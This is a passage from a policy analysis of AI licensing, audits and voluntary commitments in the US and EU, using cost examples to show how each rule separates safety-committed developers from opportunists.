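| Proposed federal reporting rule (March 2025) | 333 hours per company | Official estimate |
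| Same federal rule (March 2025) | 280–1,140 hours in the first year | Three language models |
| Draft EU AI Act, one general-purpose model (December 2023) | €0.8m–€1.4m | Salaries, interviews and costs in other industries |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things as new work. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) describes a dispute over the cost of a quality management system, which takes hundreds of thousands of euros to set up. Ben Mueller included it in an early estimate for the Center for Data Innovation, while Commission officials left it out because most companies making AI systems already had one. Both approaches can be right, since an established company may already have the system, but a new one usually doesn't, so leaving it out understates the cost to entrants.

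The rules also cover different activities. The California bill would have regulated any automated system that makes important decisions about people, so its costs would have fallen on ordinary businesses. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that rules on how people use AI are often much more onerous than rules on the models themselves. The Future Society costed the strictest EU draft then under negotiation, not the final Act. It assumed that five people would work for three months on San Francisco salaries, on top of the testing companies already did. Rinehart's estimate for New York covered a draft that required outside audits, which legislators later removed.

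The American estimates also rest on weak methods. Officials expected the federal reporting rule to take 5,000 hours across "between zero and 15 companies". The figure of 333 hours per company is based on 15 companies, and with five it would be 1,000. Rinehart notes that a government review of 200 paperwork estimates found one that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart hopes language models can do better, but nobody has compared their answers with what companies spent. The European estimates aren't independent of one another. The Future Society took its figures for documentation and quality management from the Commission's 2021 assessment, and Intellera (2022), which studied the costs to small firms, built on the study behind that assessment.

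Still, critics and supporters of regulation agree that rules for frontier developers would cost these companies little. Rinehart, a critic, concluded that complying with New York's draft would take roughly one full-time employee in the first year. At $148 an hour, a consultants' rate that Rinehart cites elsewhere, that would cost between $160,000 and $420,000. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, called the costs negligible.

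None of these estimates distinguishes committed developers from opportunists. They mostly cover the cost of documents, reports and evaluations, and leave out the profit an opportunist would lose if a rule delayed its release or made it do safety work it had meant to skip. Even the highest estimate for a general-purpose model, €1.4 million, is far below the $40 million that compliance costs a committed developer in the running example. Duties that cost so little would not deter an opportunist if the licence were valuable.

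### Exempting small developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply their heaviest duties only to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) concludes that neither law is aimed at small developers. Smaller companies that train such models still have some duties. In New York, they must publish transparency reports and report serious safety incidents, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

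Firms may stay small to avoid a rule that starts at a certain size. Many French labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees, and *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that firms cluster just below that number. It estimated that the laws cost the firms they cover the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and that workers lost the most while small firms gained.

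At today's estimated costs, AI developers have little reason to keep their revenue below a licensing threshold, since no company would turn away $10 million of sales to save $420,000. A licence costly enough to deter opportunists would change that. Suppose the licence applies above $500 million of revenue and costs a committed developer $40 million a year and an opportunist $100 million, and that each makes a 20% profit before paying for it. A committed developer would then gain by growing past $500 million only if its revenue could exceed $700 million, and an opportunist only if its revenue could exceed $1 billion. The companies just below the threshold would therefore include more than their share of opportunists, so a regulator would do well to inspect them first.

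A company can more easily plan a training run that falls just short of a computing or spending limit than hold down its revenue for long in a fast-growing market. An earlier draft of the RAISE Act covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in computing. A comment on *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a LessWrong post, pointed out that a $99 million run would not be covered, and that cheaper hardware would make it easier to stay under the limit.

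Thresholds also fail to cover small opportunists. A well-funded company with no sales falls below a revenue threshold however capable its model is. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, arguing that focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" and that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous.

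Falling training costs weaken a fixed computing threshold over time. Suppose the computing needed for some dangerous ability halves every year. If it takes 10^26 operations today, it will take 10^25 in a little over three years. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would keep that ability covered for those three years, but would also cover more developers. Estimates cited in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and international rules by the think tank CSIS, put three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen more between 10^25 and 10^26.

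The EU's AI Office can impose the full duties on a model below the threshold of 10^25 training operations if the model poses a systemic risk, so it can respond to what a model can do instead of how much computing went into it. But the Office needs evidence about models whose developers owe it little information. Short reports from smaller developers, like those New York requires, would help. A brief compulsory test for dangerous abilities would help more and cost an entrant much less than a full licence.

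### Whether large companies want licences to keep rivals out

A licence that start-ups cannot afford protects the companies that already have one, so critics suspect large developers that ask for regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made this argument in October 2026 against a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which treated models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier systems. He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Sacks repeated the criticism on November 30, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) notes that leading models now use about 100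 times as much computing as the proposed threshold.

Supporters of frontier rules reply that size thresholds spare entrants. The state laws use a revenue threshold to do this, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would also vary duties with a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). AEI, which published Rinehart's criticisms, now calls mandatory transparency the right starting point (*Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). A size threshold answers the objection as long as it includes revenue or something else that start-ups lack. Sacks's warning applies more strongly to a threshold based only on computing power, which covers more start-ups as computing gets cheaper.

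The lobbying record gives mixed support to the idea that large developers want barriers to entry. Companies seeking to burden their rivals should favour expensive duties, but CSIS reports that industry pushed back hard against SB 1047, and that compulsory outside evaluations were dropped from the California and New York laws amid industry opposition. Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's draft bill was too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make it harder than it is today to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

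A weak rule can still favour large companies. CSIS found that the bills that became law were modest and mirrored existing industry practice. Such a rule costs the leading developers almost nothing, because they already do the work, while a new company has to pay for all of it. This can happen whatever the motives of the rule's supporters, so legislators should ask which companies would have to do something new to comply.

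### Making entry cheaper without admitting everyone

A subsidy that covers only the costs both types share can help small committed developers more than opportunists. In the example with $60 million of added paperwork, a committed start-up that values its licence at $50 million would have to pay $100 million, so it would stay out. If the government did the paperwork for small applicants, the start-up would pay $40 million and enter. An opportunist of the same size would pay $100 million even then, and would stay out.

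Giving small developers free testing and ready-made record systems is safer than giving them cash, which an opportunist could take before doing any work. In The Future Society's estimate for the smallest model, documentation, quality management and outside evaluation make up €461,000 of the €824,000 total. The EU promises companies access to sandboxes, where they can test AI products under a regulator's supervision, but ACT | The App Association warns that the value of the EU-level sandbox depends on entry rules that nobody has fully specified yet. AI tools should make paperwork cheaper, so a legislature could delay some documentation duties until the tools can do most of the work.

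A provisional licence would give a start-up light duties and narrow rights, and require it to meet the full conditions only once it had grown. This suits a market in which nobody can predict which products will succeed, as with apps. Suppose a safety-committed start-up has one chance in ten of building something that makes its licence worth $300 million, and otherwise the licence is worth nothing. The licence is worth $30 million on average, so the start-up would not pay $40 million in advance to meet the full conditions. If it had to pay only after succeeding, it would expect to gain $26 million and would enter.

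An opportunist would also enter, because it would expect to gain $20 million, and would take the full licence if it succeeded. A provisional licence therefore does not separate opportunists from safety-committed developers at entry, so the regulator has to gather evidence about conduct while the developer's rights are still narrow. Duties should also increase in steps, since a sudden jump would give growing companies a reason to stay small. The European Commission has accepted that companies growing out of small-business status need a smooth transition, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

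Fees scaled to revenue deal with a smaller part of the problem. New York's Department of Financial Services, which will administer the RAISE Act, has proposed charging licensed cryptocurrency companies for the cost of supervising them (Blockworks' *NY Wants Crypto Startups To Pay 5 Times Per Year for BitLicense*). Suppose an AI authority's supervision costs $20 million a year and its ten licence holders have a combined revenue of $100 billion. If they split the bill equally, a start-up with $50 million of revenue pays $2 million, or 4% of its revenue. If they split it in proportion to revenue, the start-up pays $10,000.

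Scaling the fee does not reduce a company's internal compliance costs or help to separate safety-committed developers from opportunists. Scaling fines to revenue can have side effects. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with only a few EU visitors dropped more vendors than websites with many, and suggest that this may be because GDPR fines depend on worldwide revenue. Fines based on a developer's revenue in the country would give it less reason to abandon a small market, but would be a weaker deterrent against harm done elsewhere.

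## AI laws and bills as sorting devices

As of December 2026, no American law requires a developer to get a licence before training or releasing a frontier model. California, New York and Illinois instead require large developers to publish their own safety rules and report serious incidents. California has also set up a voluntary scheme for assessing AI, and a bill in the House of Representatives would license the assessors. The federal government came closest to licensing a model in June 2026, when export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models for more than two weeks.

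| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Developers covered | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Main duties above $500m in revenue | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Main duties above $500m in revenue | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Above $500m in revenue | Annual audit from 2028 |
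| California's SB 813 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Any that volunteer | Assessment by a state-approved body |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Tiers by revenue and spending | Annual audit, plus a licensed assessor for the largest |
| Executive order of June 2026 | In force | Any that volunteer | Federal access before release |

### How California's SB 813 lost its reward

SB 813 began as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patients' records. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, later replaced the text with a scheme for assessing AI. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces every version, which makes it easy to trace the reward for joining the scheme through the bill's drafts.

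The first version of the bill to address AI would have let California's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer sued over injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that the model was certified when the harm happened. The next version weakened this defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut. Legislators then dropped the presumption. Under the enacted text, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

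The early versions resembled a 2025 proposal by the policy analyst Dean Ball, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Under that proposal, private bodies overseen by government would certify developers that opted in, and those developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Clark and Hadfield had also proposed private regulators, but their scheme would require companies to buy oversight, while Ball's is voluntary and relies on the liability protection to attract developers. California kept the private assessors but removed most of developers' incentive to hire one.

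Losing the protection may not have made SB 813 worse at sorting developers. In the earlier safe-harbour example, meeting the standard costs a committed developer $5 million and an opportunist $12.5 million. If both have ample assets, the committed developer expects to pay $20 million in damages and the opportunist $200 million. Suppose the original defence removes all of these damages, the presumption removes half and the enacted rule removes a tenth.

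| Version of SB 813 | Committed developer's gain from joining ($m) | Opportunist's gain from joining ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against liability | 20 − 5 = 15 | 200 − 12.5 = 187.5 |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 10 − 5 = 5 | 100 − 12.5 = 87.5 |
| Enacted text | 2 − 5 = −3 | 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 |

Every version attracts the opportunist more than the committed developer. Under the enacted text, only the opportunist would join for the legal benefit alone, though it might hesitate because a victim's lawyers could ask to see the assessor's findings.

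Developers therefore need other reasons to join. An insurer might offer better terms after an independent assessment, and a hospital or bank might prefer a supplier that had passed one. But the state will publish a statement that its criteria do not endorse any AI system. This should stop customers from trusting an assessment too much, as visitors probably did with TRUSTe's seal, though it also makes the assessment less valuable to a committed developer.

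Outsiders will also learn little from a developer's decision to take part. The state approves the independent verification organisation (IVO), but nobody certifies the model. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, funding and governance, but SB 813 does not require it to name developers that did badly or ended an assessment early. Developers may pay the IVO as long as the amount does not depend on the result. They also choose their IVO, and factories' freedom to choose their auditors was part of the problem in Gujarat.

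A version from June 2026 was closer to the menu of licences in the theory. A new commission would have written a minimum standard and an advanced one for systems that went well beyond the law's requirements, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Developers could have shown commitment by choosing the advanced standard, if opportunists found it much harder to meet. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about every industry that uses AI. The enacted law has neither the commission nor the two standards. It gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide who qualifies as an IVO, so developers may have no approved assessor to hire before then.

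Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the law the first of its kind in the nation and confirms that the scheme is voluntary (*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

### Safety rules that developers write themselves

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are mandatory for large developers but let them choose what to promise. Each developer publishes a framework that explains how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. In California and Illinois, it must follow that framework.

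This choice could reveal a developer's type if auditors checked the promises and breaking them was expensive. Suppose a developer can write a vague framework or a precise one, and that a precise one brings in $30 million of extra business. Auditors find breaches of precise promises at 5% of committed developers and 25% of opportunists, as in the earlier audit example, and each breach costs $240 million in penalties. In millions of dollars, the gains from writing a precise framework are:

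- Committed developer: 30 − 0.05 × 240 = 18
- Opportunist: 30 − 0.25 × 240 = −30

The committed developer writes a precise framework, and the opportunist writes a vague one. If nobody checks, both write precise frameworks, and readers can't tell which to believe. If a precise framework brings in only $10 million, both write vague ones, because even a committed developer expects to pay $12 million in penalties for mistakes.

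New York's law would not produce the separating outcome in this example. Its fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), so an opportunist with a 25% chance of being caught would face an expected fine of at most $250,000. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. These reports can expose a careless developer, but only after something has gone wrong and the developer has noticed it. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, who may be best placed to see a developer break its promises.

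Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The auditors will have to report whether a developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess its internal controls. The state attorney general can read the reports, while the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic, which are rivals, both publicly supported the bill, so their support is little evidence of which is more committed to safety.

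Several California AI bills, including SB 53, lost their audit requirements or failed, and the Assembly committee found in July 2026 that the state had never enacted an audit requirement. Technology trade groups opposing a related bill had called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and by what standard. SB 813 addresses this by setting criteria for assessors.

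Audits of this kind check only whether a developer keeps its own promises, so an opportunist can pass by promising little.

### The FRONTIER Act would license auditors

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026. Its five original cosponsors include the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, traces the bill to a broader draft, the Great American AI Act.

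The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. To enter either of its two higher tiers, a company must meet thresholds for both total revenue and total AI development spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
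| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None |
| Large | More than $50m | At least $1bn | Annual audit of whether it follows its framework |
| Very large | More than $5bn | At least $10bn | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

Small entrants would avoid most of the cost. A start-up that has spent $200 million on AI development would mainly have to report serious incidents and publish a report when it releases a frontier model. A company that has spent $20 billion but sold nothing would have the same light duties because it would not meet the revenue threshold. If it kept its model for internal use, it would not need to publish the release report. The official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the law's coverage could not expand as a dangerous ability became cheaper to develop.

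Under the bill, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is a form of registration rather than a licence, because the statement covers names, addresses, contacts and major owners, and officials would have no power to refuse a developer on safety grounds. A closely held company would have to name everyone who had owned at least 5% of it in the past five years, which could help a regulator spot a founder who had closed one company and opened another.

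The annual audit resembles the one in Illinois, but the penalties are much larger. A developer that broke the transparency rules, which include a duty to follow its own framework, could owe up to $1 million for each day it did so. In the running example, an opportunist saves $60 million by doing only the safety work that costs it and a committed developer the same amount. A year-long breach could cost the opportunist $365 million, so auditors would need to catch about one such breach in six to make cheating unprofitable. The developer would still choose and pay the auditor, though neither could have a financial interest in the other.

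The bill also addresses developers whose commitment to safety changes. A large developer that made a material change to its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days, so it could not quietly drop an expensive promise after using it to win customers.

For very large developers, a licensed IVO would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, so an opportunist would gain less from writing weak promises. The IVO would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If new information invalidated its earlier findings, it would have to send a supplementary report within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to alert the commerce secretary.

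These rules license the auditor instead of the developer, so the government would have to sort careful assessors from lax ones. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored. This is close to the vigilant incentive that Bova and colleagues recommend.

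The incentive depends on somebody finding the failures that IVOs miss. The government could order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated auditors' readings, but the bill doesn't require random checks. The bill also protects licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so the main threat to them would be losing their licence. Each developer would choose its own IVO from a small number, and an IVO that lost one very large client might lose much of its income.

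In a June 2026 policy framework that the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic suggested paying evaluators with government money or pooled funds instead, so that they would not depend on any one developer. That would bring the scheme closer to Gujarat's central fund.

The earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have required all large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO, while the July bill requires it only of very large ones. The narrower requirement spares middle-sized committed developers some expense. Auditors would check whether middle-sized opportunists kept their promises, but no IVO would judge whether those promises were adequate.

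The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers over transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. That would probably displace much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. SB 813 might survive because it imposes no duties on developers. If it does, a small committed developer exempt from the federal audit could still volunteer for assessment in California.

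### The export controls and the voluntary framework

President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026, required agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Developers and officials would choose those partners together.

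The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned that the order's review periods and trusted-partner scheme could become mandatory in practice, although section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new AI models.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

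The US government ordered the suspension of access to Fable 5 because it was concerned about a way around the model's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no specific details. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that identified a few minor, already known software flaws, which it found other public models could also identify. It argued that no developer can yet make safeguards impossible to bypass, and that applying the government's standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases. If that is right, the standard can't separate safety-committed developers from opportunists, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing it that way.

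The controls ended on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that a licence was "no longer required" to export the models or transfer them within a country, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Lutnick said in a public post that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

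On June 26, while the controls were still in force, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. It said the government had asked for the limit after seeing its plans and the models' capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a wide release.

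### Licensing without a statute

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these events amount to licensing. Officials set the standard and decide who gets early access and when the public may use a model, though Congress has not passed a law giving them that role. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and reportedly chose not to publish it. On this view, the treatment of Anthropic implicitly threatens any developer that declines to cooperate.

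The Center, a left-leaning think tank that often opposes the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries more that a president could show favouritism by delaying one company's model while approving a rival's. The Defense Department had been trying since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

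The administration says that participation is voluntary, that the order creates no licensing system, and that the export controls responded to a national security concern. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described the talks with Anthropic as a way to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. The Center says the export controls starkly contradict the order, but the two may not conflict legally. Section 3(c) limits how officials may interpret that part of the order, while the Commerce Department's power over exports comes from elsewhere.

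The government clearly acted as a licensing authority in Anthropic's case. For 18 days, foreign access to the models required a licence, and the commerce secretary described the outcome as approval. OpenAI's case is less clear because the company agreed to a request. Outsiders can't tell whether it would have refused if Anthropic had not just lost access to its customers. Two cases in one month don't establish a lasting system, but a developer planning a release would be unwise to ignore them.

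The arrangement has serious faults as a sorting device, even if every official acts in good faith. Suppose that giving the government 30 days of access delays a release and costs a developer $50 million, while refusing brings a 20% chance of a shutdown that costs $500 million. The expected cost of refusing is then $100 million, so committed developers and opportunists would both take part, and their agreement would not help the government tell them apart. Participation would be more informative if developers could refuse without fear of punishment.

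Secrecy about which results will trigger a restriction makes the problem worse, because developers can't tell whether their safety work will help. Committed developers therefore lose part of their advantage over opportunists.

### Whether restrictions discourage candour

A regulator that restricts dangerous models relies partly on developers to report the dangers. Suppose a developer discovers that its model has a dangerous ability. If it tells the government, there is a 50% chance of a restriction that costs it $400 million. If it keeps quiet, there is a 30% chance that somebody else finds the ability and the government imposes the same restriction.

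- Expected cost of telling the government: 0.5 × 400 = $200 million
- Expected cost of keeping quiet: 0.3 × 400 = $120 million

An opportunist keeps quiet about the danger, while a committed developer reports it despite expecting to pay $80 million more as a result. The rule therefore burdens the wrong type of developer.

An additional penalty for concealment could reverse this. With a 30% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed about $267 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that knowingly misstated its risk assessments in a public report could face fines of up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, the fines would reach that level after about nine months.

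The June events are weak evidence that the government punishes candour. According to Enterprise AI World, the export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, not a confession by Anthropic. Outside researchers who find problems make silence riskier, and in this example telling the government becomes the better choice once the chance of discovery exceeds 50%. OpenAI also kept sharing information about its models after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

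A developer could still reasonably conclude from two cases that telling the government more brings more delay. Anthropic itself announced Mythos's hacking ability in April, and the Center traces the June executive order to that announcement. OpenAI shared its plans, which led to a limited launch that lasted about 12 days.

The FRONTIER Act would make restrictions more predictable. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first. A provisional order would lapse within 45 days unless a final order replaced it, and a final order would last 90 days unless renewed. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the government would have to justify the restriction, and could challenge a final order in court. In June, Anthropic had similarly said that the government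 should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent statutory process.

However, these protections would apply to a developer that hid a danger as well as one that reported it. If a chance to fix the problem halved the cost of a restriction, telling the government would still cost more than keeping quiet ($100 million compared with $60 million). To encourage disclosure, the bill would have to offer some leniency only to developers that come forward, for example by letting them keep the model available to vetted customers while they repair it.

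The bill would make its procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could describe its concern differently, for instance as one about exports to rivals, and argue that the limit did not apply.

### What Congress considered in the autumn

On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. The next day, Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, described a plan to make companies responsible for designing safe AI products and to give federal courts a role.

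A few days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that the negotiators were considering a "duty of care", which would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) summarises Reuters' reporting that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing body in 2023, were meanwhile pressing for a vote on their own AI bill.

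Asking developers for proof could sort them better than a form that everyone fills in. Suppose a committed developer can assemble its existing test records for $2 million, while an opportunist would have to spend $20 million on work it had skipped. If only a quarter of developers are asked, and the opportunist can wait for a request before doing the work, it expects to pay only $5 million. Accepting only records made before the request would make the gap much larger, because an opportunist without them could not comply at all. The law would also need to define "reasonable steps", or a committed developer could fail by guessing wrongly what officials wanted.

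In October and November the debate turned to Anthropic's draft bill, which Sacks and Hashim attacked for opposite reasons. The dispute was mainly over which developers the bill should cover and how much it should require of them. A low computing threshold with light duties would bring small committed developers into the system without giving opportunists much reason to stay out.

The permit bill that Wilkins described goes further than the FRONTIER Act because it would license the developers themselves. The permits would be compulsory, so officials could judge a developer's commitment only by how it met the permit conditions or by its decision to leave.

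## What AI developers have signed, refused and revised

No American developer has yet had to decide whether to apply for a licence to build frontier models, but the largest have decided which voluntary commitments to sign, refuse or revise. These choices are the closest available evidence of how developers would sort themselves under a licensing scheme. They are weaker evidence than an experiment, because each company chose for its own reasons, which may not have included a commitment to safety.

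### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

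- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and after release, and stop it hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the agreed steps or had promised them before. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it had no penalties or timetable. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, quoted in the article, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

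A promise that companies can break without penalty cannot separate committed developers from opportunists. Suppose signing is worth $10 million to any company, in goodwill and in a lower chance of strict legislation. The committed developer and the opportunist both gain that amount, so both sign. In the race model by Han and colleagues, a developer that pledged falsely and faced no penalty earned far more than the honest partner that believed it.

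Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to reports that Stan (2026) summarises in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. A company that drafts its own obligations will probably choose ones it can easily meet, whether or not it is committed to safety. The signatories' comments did not distinguish committed developers from opportunists either. Both Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord a start, although Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls Amodei the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down.

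In December the companies agreed that by December 31 each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its controls, and that by January 31, 2027, each would have minimum internal standards in place. The commitment on the board committee is weaker. The companies "will aim" to have it meet by the same date, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

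An outside audit could make the accord informative if a bad result hurt the company. Suppose the auditor costs $2 million, which leaves each signatory with a gain of $8 million, and finds breaches at 5% of committed developers and 25% of opportunists, as in the earlier examples. If a finding of breach costs a company between $32 million and $160 million, the committed developer still signs and the opportunist refuses. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so customers and officials may never see a bad result. Each company also hires its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories did.

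### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Code of Practice, written by independent experts, is a voluntary way to show compliance with those duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act.

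Signing the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mainly makes it easier for developers to prove that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty and trust than other ways of proving compliance. Jon Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab compares this to a safe harbour, since regulators will generally treat adherence to the code as proof of compliance. Companies that do not sign must show that their own arrangements meet the Act's requirements.

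The Commission lists 21 full signatories to the code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The table compares the main developers' choices on the code and the accord.

| Company | White House accord (2026) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed in full |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed in full |
| Google | Signed | Signed in full |
| xAI | Signed | Signed the safety chapter only |
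| Meta | Signed | Refused |
| Nvidia | Signed | Not on the list |
| Microsoft | Did not sign | Signed in full |
| Amazon | Did not sign | Signed in full |

Signatures are not a reliable sign of commitment. Meta signed the accord but not the code, while Microsoft and Amazon did the reverse, so the two documents give opposite answers about which companies are more committed. Microsoft and Amazon had the chance to sign the accord, because Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the others agreed it.

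Signing the code may have required nothing of some signatories. An earlier copy of the Commission's list had 28 names, of which eight no longer appear, and one has been added. Those that left, such as Lawise and Humane Technology, are not well known for building general-purpose models, so the code may have required little of them. The list gives no reason for the changes.

### What a refusal could mean

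Meta said the code created legal uncertainties and objected to what it saw as regulatory overreach. A developer might refuse because it wants to do less safety work, because it has a genuine legal worry, or because it hopes to bargain for softer rules. The figures below extend the running example and show why an outsider would struggle to tell a legal worry from a wish to do less. Proving compliance costs $5 million with the code and $15 million without it. An opportunist that refuses also hopes to persuade regulators to accept safety work that costs it $60 million instead of $100 million. One committed developer believes the copyright chapter would cost it an extra $30 million.

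| Developer | Cost if it signs ($m) | Cost if it refuses ($m) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 40 + 5 = 45 | 40 + 15 = 55 | Signs |
| Opportunist | 100 + 5 = 105 | 60 + 15 = 75 | Refuses |
| Committed, with a copyright worry | 40 + 5 + 30 = 75 | 40 + 15 = 55 | Refuses |

Partial signing helps a little in separating committed developers from opportunists. A committed developer worried only about copyright could sign the safety chapter alone, as xAI did, at a cost of $45 million in safety work and proof. Meta did not do this, so copyright is unlikely to have been its only objection. But its complaint about overreach may have covered the safety chapter too, and a company can think a rule is badly drafted and still do the work the rule is meant to ensure.

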